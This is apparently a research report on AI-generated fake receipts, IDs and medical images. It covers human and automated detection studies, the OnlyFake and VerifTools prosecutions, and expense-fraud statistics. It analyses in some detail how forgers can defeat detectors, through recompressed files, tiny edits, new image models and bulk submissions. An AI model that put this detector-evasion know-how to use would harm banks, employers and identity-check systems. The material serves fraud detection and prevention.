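There seems to be no published test of professional document examiners on AI-generated licences or bank statements. The closest large study concerns passport photographs. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) tested 469 staff from more than 40 countries, including border guards, passport case handlers and document examiners. The fakes were morphs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. Experts retouched them to remove visible flaws.

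Staff were right 64.1% of the time on average when they saw the suspect photograph beside a trusted one from a border gate. When they saw only the suspect photograph, 410 of them averaged 59.0%. The 103 students who saw both photographs averaged 56.9%, so the professionals had a modest advantage. Individual staff scores ranged from 19.75% to 99.5%.

The type of work mattered more than the length of training. Specialists who compare faces professionally averaged 72.6% when they had a trusted photograph for comparison, and 12 of the 44 scored above 90%. Staff with more than five years' training in document examination averaged 64.1%, while those with none averaged 65.1%. Godage and colleagues knew of no thorough training programme for spotting morphs, so these people had mostly trained for other tasks. The results concern only the portrait, whereas a document examiner would normally also have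 the paper, the ink and the rest of the passport. The morphs also predate current image models.

Examiners have more evidence behind them when it comes to handwriting. Scientific American described an FBI-funded study in which 86 forensic document examiners made 100 handwriting comparisons, and quoted a commentator who saw it as statistical support for the profession's claims. It is less clear whether this skill carries over to AI. *Generative adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures* (2025) tested traditional methods on signatures from an older type of image generator. It found features that would let an examiner reject them, but mostly because the signatures had poor visual quality, which later generators could fix. In February 2026, a forensic committee at NIST, the US standards agency, still listed as a research need whether examiners can tell machine-generated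 writing from human writing. A companion NIST document lists the same need for AI-generated handwriting and quotes a prediction that examiners' advantage over lay people "will wane".

Like document reviewers, radiologists examine images for a living. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists a mix of real chest X-rays and fakes from GPT-Image-2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image. The radiologists caught 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real images. They caught 56.1% of the fakes generated from text alone, but only 34.0% of those based on a real, healthy X-ray. If the same is true of documents, a genuine statement with a local edit will be harder to spot than a fully synthetic one. However, the comparison applies only to appearance, because an X-ray has no account numbers or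 totals to check.

### Warnings, comparisons and rare fakes

In most of these experiments, participants were told to look for fakes, but people doing ordinary work get no such instruction. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study that tested radiologists both with and without a warning. Seventeen radiologists first rated the technical quality of images without knowing the study's purpose. Asked afterwards if anything had seemed unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that fakes were present, they classified 75% of the images correctly. The first figure is a share of radiologists and the second a share of images, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that reviewers who aren't thinking about AI can overlook fakes they could identify after a warning. The loan processors, who had no warning, marked 87% of the forged files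 "clear".

A warning can also make people suspect genuine documents, as Tan's participants did with receipts. An employer who circulates an alarming memo about AI receipts may catch more fakes but also accuse more honest employees. Measuring both effects requires a test that includes genuine documents.

Online experiments also deny participants tools and information that trained staff normally have. Tan's participants could not zoom in, telephone the shop or read the rest of the case file, and a court would also hear testimony. The results of such experiments apply most directly to people who decide from a picture on a screen, such as a shop's refund team or a platform moderator. A bank's fraud specialist who can request another document or contact the issuer may do much better, even if they are no better at spotting fakes by eye.

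Fakes are easier to detect beside a genuine image. When Wang and colleagues took fakes that a radiologist had missed and showed each one next to a real X-ray, detection improved. But the radiologist knew that one of the two was fake, so a guess had a 50% chance of being right. Receipt reviewers rarely have the genuine version for comparison. ID reviewers can compare the photo with the applicant's selfie, which can expose a wrong face but not a false address.

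Fakes are also much rarer at work than in these tests. Half of the pictures that Tan's participants saw were generated, as were three-quarters of Zhang's receipts. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) assumes that attacks with manipulated photographs are rare at borders compared with legitimate crossings. An officer who sees hundreds of genuine passports between fakes has little reason to expect the next one to be false. Officers who aren't told which passports were fake also have few chances to learn from their mistakes.

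## Tests of automated detectors

In published tests, automated detectors do well on fakes that resemble their training material. They often do much worse on fakes from a new image model, on files that an app has recompressed, and on kinds of document missing from their training material.

### The clues that detectors use

Many detectors look for a part of the picture whose history differs from the rest. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and rounds off the fine detail in each, leaving a pattern that depends on the software's settings. If a forger pastes in a total from another picture, the patch may carry a different pattern. Cameras also leave faint noise across a photograph. TruFor, a detector that researchers often use for comparison, was trained to recognize the normal pattern of this noise and marks areas where it changes.

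Other detectors look for traces left by the image model. Many models enlarge a small internal version of the picture into the final one, which creates regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. A detector named NPR measures these relationships. Unlike a watermark, they are unintended, and a newer model may not leave them.

Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues report in *TGIF2* that tools that locate edits can find a patch pasted into a photograph but struggle when a model has regenerated the whole image. Tools that recognise regenerated images cannot show where the edit is. A company that receives both altered and fully synthetic receipts may therefore need both kinds of tool.

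Software can also read the document and look for wrong sums or implausible details, as the language models in the receipt experiments did. *SEED* (2026), an entry in a document-forgery contest, includes a sample of the report that contestants' software had to produce, with a verdict, the location of each suspected edit and reasons. One reason is that a meeting time of 5:00 a.m. "contradicts standard business practice". Another is that the letters "a.m." are out of line, which is better evidence because some meetings do take place at that hour.

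Software can examine a PDF's metadata, fonts and internal structure, but these checks don't help with a photograph of a paper receipt. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) describes a small prototype that compares a PDF with the usual pattern of files from the same issuer. At its normal cut-off, it flagged all the simpler forgeries in the test and none of the genuine documents. Without the issuer's pattern, the same analysis also flagged every genuine document, and raising the cut-off made it miss every forgery. Even with the pattern, the prototype accepted a forgery made to match the issuer's file structure.

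### Why a small edit is hard to find

A forger needs to change only a few digits to inflate an expense claim. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AIForge-Doc*, assembled 4,061 pictures of receipts and forms in which an image model had redrawn only one numeric field. The median edit covered 0.92% of the picture, or 5,589 pixels, about the area of a square 75 pixels wide.

If a detector averages its evidence over the whole picture, an edit to 1% of a receipt barely changes the score. Suppose the detector gives the altered area a suspicion score of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. The average is 0.108, compared with 0.1 for an untouched receipt. Using the highest score instead avoids this problem but can flag genuine receipts, which also have many small areas that might look odd, such as a crease or a smudge.

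Shrinking images before analysis may also remove the relevant detail. Wu and colleagues ran TruFor on images shrunk to fit within 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Some of their forms were scans 7,016 pixels tall, so a digit 60 pixels high would have shrunk to about 9 pixels.

Other detectors examine only a crop from the centre of the image, although the total on a receipt is usually near the bottom. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, ran detectors on 25 crops from each of a set of AI-generated pictures and compared the score of the central crop with that of the crop rated most likely to be AI-generated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the two scores averaged 0.33 for documents and 0.24 for photographs of ordinary scenes. The detectors found more evidence in areas with more text and little in blank paper.

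An AI edit lacks some of the traces that a manual edit leaves. Wu and colleagues point out that an image model generates new pixels, so detectors find no duplicated patch and no seam between areas with different compression. The noise in the new area can also closely resemble the noise around it.

### The two AIForge-Doc tests

Wu and colleagues ran three existing detectors on 812 of their forgeries and the 812 genuine originals. The detectors were TruFor, the language model GPT-4o, and DocTamper, which had been trained on documents with conventional text edits. GPT-4o scored an AUC of 0.509, no better than guessing.

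In April 2026 a successor collection followed, made with the newer GPT-Image-2. Scam AI lists 3,066 forgeries in it, and ChannelNews reported the results.

| Detector | AUC on older forgeries | AUC on AIForge-Doc | AUC on the GPT-Image-2 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.96 | 0.751 | 0.599 |
| DocTamper | 0.98 | 0.563 | 0.585 |

People who judged this collection were right only 50.1% of the time. That figure is based on 365 votes, so with sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 55%. When GPT-Image-2 was asked to judge its own forgeries, it classified nearly 85% of them as genuine, and more detailed instructions made its answers worse.

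Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores come from different kinds of picture as well as different kinds of edit, so AI editing alone may not explain the fall from 0.96 to 0.751. TruFor's developers measured the 0.96 on photographs of ordinary scenes with conventional edits.

*Venus-DeFakerOne* (GuangJian Team, 2026), from the Chinese payments company Ant Group, suggests that detectors' performance depends a good deal on the kind of picture. TruFor classified only 60.9% of DocTamper's test documents correctly, and those documents contain no AI edits. DocTamper's own detector classified 64.3% correctly, despite its published AUC of 0.98. Accuracy at one cut-off is not comparable with AUC, and a badly placed cut-off can make a good detector look poor. Still, the older detectors had trouble with documents before image models could edit them convincingly. The later fall in TruFor's AUC,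 from 0.751 to 0.599, is better evidence that newer image models leave fewer traces, since both collections consist of receipts and forms.

GPT-4o's result is also limited by the prompt it was given. Wu and colleagues asked it whether any number had been digitally altered, but did not ask it to add up the items. An instruction to check the sum might have helped where an edit changed a price and left the total alone. It would not have exposed the many edits that changed a telephone number or part of an address.

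*AIForge-Doc* again lists Simiao Ren of Scam AI as corresponding author. Scam AI publishes both collections and benefits when free detectors perform badly, but other researchers can download the collections and repeat the tests, which makes the AUCs easier to trust than an ordinary vendor's figures.

### Detectors trained on newer fakes

Teams that train detectors on recent forgeries report much better results. The GuangJian Team trained its detector, DeFakerOne, on 12.5 million images, including more than two million private documents. DeFakerOne scored 95.77% in a test on pictures from GPT-Image-2.

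That figure means 68 correct answers out of 71. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 99%, and only about 14 of the 71 were documents. The team describes how it generated the test pictures but mentions no genuine ones, so the score does not seem to measure false rejections. DeFakerOne's results on larger document collections vary widely. It was right on 99.6% of DocTamper's main test set, after training on other DocTamper images, but on only 54.9% of a collection of altered text in street scenes.

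Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, tested four recent detectors that had all scored above 90% on older datasets. Their accuracy ranged from 57% to 83% on pictures from GPT-Image-2 and from 72% to 81% on pictures from Google's Nano Banana 2. Zhang and colleagues then trained their own detector on half of the new images and tested it on the other half. It caught 81% of the fake documents, tables and screenshots from GPT-Image-2 and wrongly flagged about 5% of the genuine images as fake.

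However, the training and test halves came from the same two image models. A detector trained this way has learned to recognize those models' pictures, but a forger can use another model, and developers release new ones every few months. The pessimistic AIForge-Doc results differ from the optimistic ones mostly because of this gap between training material and new fakes.

Several studies have measured the gap by varying test conditions. *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image* (Qu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest of these tests, with 793,731 fakes across 108 kinds of image. Its detector, DS-Net, classifies each picture as genuine, fully generated or partly edited, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,095 genuine and generated pictures of receipts, tables, posters and screenshots, with all the fakes made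 by GPT-Image-2. Fu and colleagues used one method to generate fakes of both documents and ordinary scenes, then set each detector to accept 95% of genuine images. DDA performed best.

| Detector and measure | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| DS-Net, accuracy (Qu and colleagues) | 93.2% with familiar image models | 80.8% with new ones |
| NPR, share of fakes caught (Wang and colleagues) | 81.2% in the original files | Almost none after JPEG compression |
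| DeFakerOne, accuracy (GuangJian Team) | 91.8% on unaltered images | 76.2% after JPEG compression |
| DDA, share of fakes caught (Fu and colleagues) | 72.7% of fake photographs | 59.4% of fake documents |

#### New image models

DS-Net did worst on forgeries that people made by hand with four commercial apps. Its accuracy fell to 61.7%, and it became very poor at locating the edits. Qu and colleagues think the apps use private image models and then process the picture in ways that hide the model's traces. These forgeries are probably the most realistic part of their test, because an ordinary forger is likely to use an app.

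#### Recompressed files

Messaging services and upload forms often compress pictures, so a bank or insurer may never see the original file. Compression removes the fine detail that many detectors depend on. Wang and colleagues tested five specialised detectors, of which NPR was by far the best. When they saved their TextRich pictures at a moderate JPEG quality, NPR missed nearly every fake in all six categories.

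NPR's good result on the original files may also have been partly due to a difference in file formats. The generated pictures were PNG files, which lose no detail, while some of the genuine ones were JPEGs. A detector could score well by treating the absence of JPEG compression as a sign of AI. Fu and colleagues avoided this by saving all their generated images as high-quality JPEGs. They also left out many older detectors, because earlier research had found that even this light compression reduced their accuracy to nearly 50%.

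*DocQT* (2026) makes a related criticism of the tests. Detectors that locate edits reached an F1 score of 0.900 on a collection where every file had the same compression settings. On two more varied collections, with equal exposure in training, the best scores were 0.418 and 0.259. Training on a wider range of real compression settings reduced the pixels that one detector wrongly flagged in a company's working documents from 56 to 9 per 100,000.

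#### Unfamiliar documents

The evidence on new kinds of document is mixed. Fu and colleagues tested detectors trained mainly on photographs and found that their AUC was about 7 points lower on documents. DS-Net was trained on many kinds of document, and it was still 94.0% accurate on new kinds if its training had covered the image model. When the kind of document and the image model were both new, accuracy fell to 67.9%. Training on many kinds of document therefore seems to solve much of the problem with new kinds, but not the problem with new image models.

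A detector's accuracy can still depend heavily on a document's layout. In the TextRich tests, NPR caught almost none of the fake tables, even in the original files. The language model Qwen3.5-27B caught 84.7% of the fake receipts and rejected only 3.7% of the genuine ones, but it caught 6.9% of the fake tables. A bank statement is largely a table, so a good result on receipts may be weak evidence of how well a detector would do on statements.

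### Choosing a cut-off

*DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 published detectors on eight collections of altered documents without retraining them. These detectors give every pixel a suspicion score, and the usual practice is to flag pixels that score above 0.5. Many of the detectors ranked altered pixels above genuine ones reasonably well, with AUCs of 0.76 or more, but their verdicts at the 0.5 cut-off were useless, with F1 scores close to zero.

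Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results to the small size of the edits. Edits covered 10% to 30% of the picture in the photograph collections used to develop these detectors, but only 0.27% to 4.17% in the document collections, so a cut-off that suited the photographs was badly wrong for the documents. The best possible cut-off raised F1 to between two and ten times its former value. In the cases they tried, adjusting the cut-off on ten images from the same collection achieved 39% to 55% of that improvement.

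This is encouraging for a company that has some confirmed forgeries of its own, because changing a cut-off costs much less than training a new detector. TruFor's results on AIForge-Doc suggest that its verdicts might be improved too. Its AUC was 0.916 for telling altered pixels from genuine ones but only 0.751 for whole pictures, so it often found evidence in the right place that its overall verdict did not reflect. DocTamper's AUC of 0.563 is too close to chance for any cut-off to make its verdicts reliable.

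All eight collections predate generative editing. Ren of Scam AI is again the corresponding author. A company also has to check any cut-off on new material, because Korshunov and colleagues' cut-offs for ID cards did not carry over even to other material in the same collection.

### Tests of ID checks

Das and colleagues tested publicly available models on synthetic ID cards that were new to the models. Even the strongest model missed more than 25% of the fakes at settings meant for security use. These were research and general-purpose models, whereas banks buy commercial products that may also read the barcode and compare the card with known templates.

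The US Department of Homeland Security tested such products in a 2025 trial that set separate targets for accepted fakes and rejected genuine IDs. Error rates varied widely. According to Biometric Update, one of the seven products met the target for accepted fakes, a different one met the target for rejected genuine IDs, and none met both. The genuine IDs came from only two states, Maryland and California, so the trial did not cover the full variety of American licences.

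The public record of these government tests is incomplete. Biometric Update's *DHS S&T invites applications for ID document authenticity track of RIVR* reports that checking whether an ID was authentic had proved a major challenge in the previous round, and that the full results for that part remained unpublished. In the 2025 trial, the department gave the products anonymous labels, so a bank cannot look up its own supplier unless the supplier identifies itself, as Microblink did. Firms with good results have the most reason to do so. The results also cover forgeries of every kind, so they cannot show whether commercial products are better than the research detectors at catching forgeries made with image models.

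### What a flag is worth when fakes are rare

In the earlier examples, 2% of the documents were fake, and false alarms already outnumbered the fakes caught. When fakes are rarer, even a much better detector has this problem. Suppose a company checks 100,000 receipts, of which 200 are fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes and flags only 2% of the genuine receipts. Both rates are better than Qwen3.5-27B's on the receipts in TextRich, but the detector would still flag 1,996 genuine receipts while catching 180 fakes.

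| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake receipts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Genuine receipts | 1,996 | 97,804 | 99,800 |
| All receipts | 2,176 | 97,824 | 100,000 |

Only 180 of the 2,176 flags (about 8%) are right, so an employer who treated each flag as proof would wrongly accuse about eleven people for every forger.

For at least half of its flags to be right, the detector could flag no more than 180 genuine receipts, a false rejection rate of about 0.18%. Few published tests are large enough to measure a rate that low. TextRich has 986 genuine receipts, so a detector with that rate would raise about two false alarms on them. A detector that raised none in a test of that size could still raise hundreds in a year's expense claims.

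A second check can help if it makes different mistakes. If the company put the 2,176 flagged receipts through another check with the same error rates but independent errors, that check would flag 162 fakes and about 40 genuine receipts. Four in five flags would then be right, but another 18 fakes would be missed. Two image detectors are unlikely to be that independent, because the same crease or heavy compression can mislead both. The card payment record would be a better second check, since it does not depend on the picture.

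## Criminal cases against sellers of fake IDs

In 2024 the journalist Joseph Cox tried a forged ID from the website OnlyFake on a working identity check, which the testers of image models did not do. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* reports that the site first made a Californian driving licence with details he chose, which appeared to have been photographed on a fluffy carpet. A second OnlyFake ID passed the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. This single test does not show how often OKX's check failed. *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of Cox's later interview with the site's founder, reports that former employees later said OKX tightened its checks after the test.

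### The OnlyFake prosecution

Yurii Nazarenko, the Ukrainian founder of OnlyFake, pleaded guilty in February 2026 to conspiracy to commit fraud with identification documents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, his site offered driving licences for all 50 US states and passports for the US and about 56 other countries. Customers could choose an image that looked like a scan or like a photograph of a document on a table, and they could buy packages of up to 1,000. The site generated at least 10,000 documents between about 2021 and 2024. FBI agents began making test purchases in May 2024, and Romania extradited Nazarenko in September 2025.

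Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million, which the Department describes as the site's proceeds. At its price of about $15 per document, the site would have had to sell about 80,000 to earn that much. The Department's figure of 10,000 documents is a minimum, so the real number may be several times higher, unless the site also earned money in other ways. OnlyFake claimed in its advertising that it made up to 20,000 documents a day.

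The offence carries up to 15 years in prison, but in June 2026 a Manhattan federal judge sentenced Nazarenko to the year he had already spent in custody, as Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports. Prosecutors dropped the other six counts and the court ordered his removal to Ukraine, according to *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026), a report on the court filings by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. He spent about two more months in immigration detention before the US deported him in August. The Justice Department calls the charges among the first for digital fake IDs, so there are few earlier sentences to compare with his.

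### How much of OnlyFake was AI

Press coverage mostly accepted OnlyFake's claim that it used "neural networks." Law360 describes the site as driven by artificial intelligence, and eSecurity Planet's *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty* calls it AI-powered. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention AI.

*The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026), published that November, reports Nazarenko's own account, in which AI played a late and limited part. He started by editing passports by hand in Photoshop, and a good forgery could take him a week. He then made templates to speed up the work, and later built a website that filled them in with the details customers entered. He added generative AI only when it became mainstream. According to Antipov's summary, the AI generated faces and backgrounds, and the templates came from high-quality scans of real IDs that Nazarenko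 bought through Telegram.

This fits what Vinogradov inferred from the site's public samples. The two accounts rest on different evidence, so their agreement is reassuring. Nazarenko also had more reason to exaggerate his use of AI while he was selling IDs than to play it down after he was sentenced. But his account is hard to check because he panicked after the 2024 article and destroyed his laptop and emails, according to *An AI Fraud Kingpin's Confessions* (Cox, 2026).

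If the account is right, the fonts, layout and security patterns on an OnlyFake passport came from a real passport. Vinogradov found that image models did badly at these details. AI supplied a new face and setting for each picture, which a template cannot do. This probably mattered most for bulk orders, because a bank could easily link a hundred licences that all showed the same man or were photographed on the same carpet.

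The OKX test is therefore still weak evidence about fully synthetic passports. The figure of 10,000 OnlyFake documents is not a count of AI-generated IDs, because sales began around 2021, before Nazarenko added the AI, and the Justice Department does not say how many of the pictures were made even partly with it.

### Larger sellers without AI

VerifTools, a rival site that used template forgery and apparently no AI, produced far more documents than prosecutors attributed to OnlyFake. SecurityWeek's *VerifTools Fake ID Operation Dismantled by Law Enforcement* describes how visitors uploaded a passport photo, typed in false details, paid, and downloaded the finished image.

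Dutch police and the FBI took VerifTools down in August 2025. Investigators then spent months examining its servers, and Help Net Security's *Seized VerifTools servers expose 915,655 fake IDs, 8 arrested* reports that the site had 636,847 registered users and had generated 915,655 documents since May 2023, or more than 1,000 a day. Some of these may have been previews that nobody paid for, but customers paid about $1.47 million for 236,002 US-related images in the last 14 months, an average of $6.23 each.

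TechTreek allegedly sold a cruder product, digital templates of passports, licences and Social Security cards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Charged with Operating Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Montana Driver’s Licenses* announced an indictment in December 2025 against Zahid Hasan of Dhaka, who allegedly sold the templates. More than 1,400 customers allegedly paid over $2.9 million across four years, or about $2,000 each. At list prices, $2,000 would buy more than 140 templates, so many of the customers were probably forging in quantity or reselling. No court has ruled on the accusations.

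| | OnlyFake | VerifTools | TechTreek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | At least 10,000 | 915,655 | No figure given |
| Price | About $15 | From $9 | $9.37 to $14.05 |
| Money | $1.2 million forfeited | About $6.4 million traced by the FBI | More than $2.9 million alleged |
| AI in the official account | None; Nazarenko describes faces and backgrounds | None | None |
| Result | Guilty plea, a year served | Servers seized, some users arrested | Indictment |

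The prices and the $6.4 million for VerifTools come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*. Cheap forged IDs were therefore on sale in huge numbers without generative AI. A bank that blames image models for every forged licence it receives may be looking for the wrong flaws.

Closing the sites has not ended the trade. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the operators of VerifTools announced a relaunch on a new domain on 28 August, a day after the seizure. OnlyFake also had imitators, and the FBI has shut down some of them.

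### Cases where someone did use an image model

Reports that name an image model, or AI in general, mostly concern people who forged a document for themselves. In Austria, a 27-year-old engineer submitted a false medical diploma to a regional medical association, hoping to be listed as a doctor. OECD's *Austrian Man Sentenced for Using ChatGPT to Forge Medical Diploma* (2026) records a five-month suspended sentence. The summary, which is AI-generated, names ChatGPT as the tool but does not explain how the court knew.

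In other cases, the evidence that AI was used is usually a confession. A man in Osaka admitted using generative AI on his home computer to forge a disabled parking permit, according to OECD's *Man Uses Generative AI to Forge Disabled Parking Permit in Osaka* (2026). In Washington State, a woman used a stolen identity and an altered licence to apply for finance on a pickup truck worth more than $70,000. Deputies say she acknowledged making the licence with AI, according to Bureau of AI's *South Carolina woman arrested after allegedly using an AI-made fake driver's license*. In West Bengal, a man showed traffic police a fake police card and demanded that they find him a car home. He allegedly admitted making the card with AI, according to Prokerala's *Man arrested in Bengal for threatening traffic cops* (2026).

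The New Indian Express' *Mumbai man held over fake PMO ID card* (2026) reports that police in Mumbai told a court a suspect had used ChatGPT to forge an ID card from the Indian prime minister's office. They had arrested him at a luxury mall and found more forged documents when they searched his home.

A confession is reasonable evidence that a suspect used AI, but little evidence of how. A suspect who says "I used AI" could mean that a model drew the whole card or that an app tidied up the photograph. A record of the suspect's requests to the model would be much more informative.

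Prosecutors also have little need to establish whether a seller used AI. A New Jersey man pleaded guilty in August 2026 to producing false identification documents after US investigators found false licences, passports and bank cards in his iCloud account, according to the IRS's *NJ man pleads guilty to document fraud* (2026). His crime is the same whether he used an image model or Photoshop. Court records therefore probably leave out some uses of AI, while headlines exaggerate its role in other cases.

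A Turkish case involved AI on a larger scale, though only for portraits. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake IDs Used in Driving License Exam Fraud Uncovered in Turkey* (2026) describes a network that generated photographs resembling driving-test candidates so that impostors could sit the test for them. The network used the photographs on official identity cards, and police made 20 arrests across six provinces. If the state issued those cards, everything on them except the portrait was genuine, and inspecting the printing would not have revealed the fraud.

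In the cases where these reports explain how the crime came to light, nobody had noticed traces of AI in a picture. The truck buyer's victim received an alert about the finance application. The officers in West Bengal were suspicious of the man before they scanned his card, and police in Osaka were already investigating a parking violation. These reports would not include people whose forgeries looked right and whose stories were plausible.

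### What a forged ID buys

Most buyers use the picture of a forged ID to open an account in an invented name or to take over an existing account by posing as its owner. The FBI's investigation of VerifTools began in 2022 with a conspiracy in which people used stolen identity information to get into other people's cryptocurrency accounts.

Criminals can also use an account in a false name to launder money. They receive stolen funds in the account, then convert them to cryptocurrency or send them on. Investigators who ask the bank for the customer's identity get the details of someone who does not exist or was not involved. Antipov reports that Nazarenko, however, cashed out OnlyFake's earnings through an exchange account in his own name.

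Some forgers use fake IDs to borrow money themselves. Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools* describes two brothers in India who allegedly found other people's identity documents online, altered them with AI editing apps, and took out more than 70 loans worth over 10 million rupees. The lenders did not require physical verification. The case came to light when a man in Delhi discovered loans against his tax number, and police have identified about 50 people, all named Gaurav, whose documents the brothers may have misused. If the allegations are true, this is the clearest example here of people repeatedly using AI-edited IDs to get money from lenders.

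A forged ID can also help someone get a job. In February 2024 a UN panel of experts wrote to OnlyFake that North Korean IT workers were using its passports and licences, according to Antipov. The documents helped them register on freelance job sites, social networks and payment services, and find work under false names. Nazarenko refused to give the panel the information it requested, so the public evidence about these customers consists largely of the panel's letter and his account of it.

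There is better evidence for the wider practice. A 2026 joint government advisory published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, says that such workers aim to send their salaries to North Korean agencies, and that some steal data and cryptocurrency from their employers. It also says that they increasingly use AI to hide their identities. An employer who accepts a picture of a licence from a remote applicant may therefore lose data and cryptocurrency as well as the wages.

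teiss' *FBI and Dutch police dismantle VerifTools marketplace for fake IDs* lists bank fraud and fraudulent benefit claims among the uses of the fake IDs, and reports that some younger customers only wanted to get round age restrictions. Dutch police ordered two girls aged 15 and 16 to report to them over their use of the site.

### Why bulk supply matters

A forgery that nearly always fails can still be worth buying in quantity. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of passing and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one pass is

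$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

At the average VerifTools price of $6.23, those 100 pictures would cost about $620, which a buyer could easily recover from a single bank account. Buyers can also offset a better check by making more attempts. If the bank cuts each picture's chance of passing to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is only about 10%, but with one of OnlyFake's packages of 1,000 it rises to 63% again.

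The attempts are rarely independent. Forgeries from one template can share a flaw, so a bank may reject the whole batch if its software recognises the flaw, or accept many of them if it has never seen it. Banks can also link applications that share a portrait, a background or a phone. AI-generated faces and scenes are most useful to a seller of templates here, because they let a forger vary the portraits and backgrounds easily, which makes the attempts harder to link.

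Police in Spain say a suspect in Murcia tried 38 times, under more than 30 identities, to obtain electronic signature certificates, using software that altered his face live on camera. OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026) reports that the software briefly failed and showed his real face. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of exposure, 38 independent attempts would give about a 32% chance of at least one success and the same chance of getting caught at least once.

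Automation may also reduce the work of applying repeatedly. Police in Israel suspect a 20-year-old of using AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) to impersonate dozens of people and open bank accounts in their names, according to Israel National News' *20-year-old man suspected of stealing dozens of identities using AI agents* (2026).

### Forgeries that leave no record

The totals from these cases count pictures made or money received. They do not show how many forgeries were submitted to banks or exchanges, or how many of those were accepted. A buyer might never submit a picture, or might submit the same one to ten exchanges. The Justice Department says OnlyFake's documents let people get around KYC checks, but it does not say how many accounts were involved.

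Arrests are an even worse guide to how common the practice is. By April 2026, Dutch police had arrested eight suspected VerifTools users and ordered nine more to report. VerifTools had 636,847 registrations, so those 17 people amount to about one for every 37,000 registrations. Many of the other users presumably live outside the Netherlands, and some may have registered twice or never bought anything.

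Police learned much of what they know about VerifTools from the servers they seized. Someone who makes a single ID at home with an image model has no supplier with a customer list, and if the model runs on their own computer, no company has a record of the request. If forgers move from template shops to image models, prosecutions could become rarer even as forgery becomes more common.

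## Counts of fake receipts and IDs from checking companies

Companies that check documents see many forgeries that never reach the police, including homemade ones. The most quoted count comes from AppZen, which sells software that audits employees' expense claims. In March 2025, none of the fake receipts AppZen flagged were made by AI. Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts* reported that by September, AI-made receipts were about 14% of the fraudulent documents AppZen found. CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* put them at 70.8% of its fake receipts by mid-May 2026. The rest were template forgeries, which had made up nearly all of AppZen's fake receipts a year earlier.

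### Small numbers behind a large percentage

PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) puts the count behind the series at 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, with claims totaling $148,143. That averages about $101 per receipt, and about two receipts and $199 per employee. Thrift (2026), writing for a company that sells bookkeeping software, adds in *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Drive Most Expense Fraud* that the receipts came from a twelve-month period. One of the ten largest US companies by revenue accounted for 340 of them, or 23%.

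The 70.8% is a share of fake receipts, not of all receipts. AppZen's technology chief, Kunal Verma, told CTMfile that fakes of every kind are still "an extremely small percentage of all receipts". PYMNTS's headline wrongly gives the figure as 71% of "expense fraud", which also includes claims made with genuine receipts, such as a family dinner passed off as a client meal. AppZen's percentage leaves those claims out. Fox Business applied the earlier 14% to fraudulent documents submitted to employers in general, although AppZen sees only its own customers' claims.

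The rise in the AI-made share from 0% to 70.8% also does not show how much receipt fraud grew. If template forgeries had stayed at 100 a month, employees would have had to add about 242 AI-made receipts a month to reach that share, more than tripling the total. If employees had instead switched from templates to chatbots, 71 AI-made receipts out of an unchanged total of 100 would have produced about the same share.

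Better detection may also explain part of the rise, because companies that look harder for fakes usually find more. OpenAI released ChatGPT's new image generator only in late March 2025, so a zero for that month is unsurprising. The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it's AI vs AI* (2025) reports that AppZen's chief executive, Anant Kale, then saw social media posts about making receipts with it and thought, "this is too easy". Expense-software companies responded by adding tools to detect chatbot-made receipts.

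Verma says employees deliberately keep the amounts small enough for automatic approval. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* puts the median fake receipt at about $32, and PYMNTS puts the average template forgery at $182. These amounts fit Verma's explanation, but real lunches and taxi rides often cost about $32 too. Comparing the fakes with the same employees' genuine receipts would give better evidence of intent.

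A few people also account for much of the total. Thrift reports that one telecom employee claimed $12,900 with 11 receipts, nearly 9% of the money in AppZen's count. Another employee, at a European optical retailer, submitted 45 fakes across 15 expense reports. The 745 people averaged two receipts each, so most of them cannot have submitted fakes on that scale.

### What workers told Emburse

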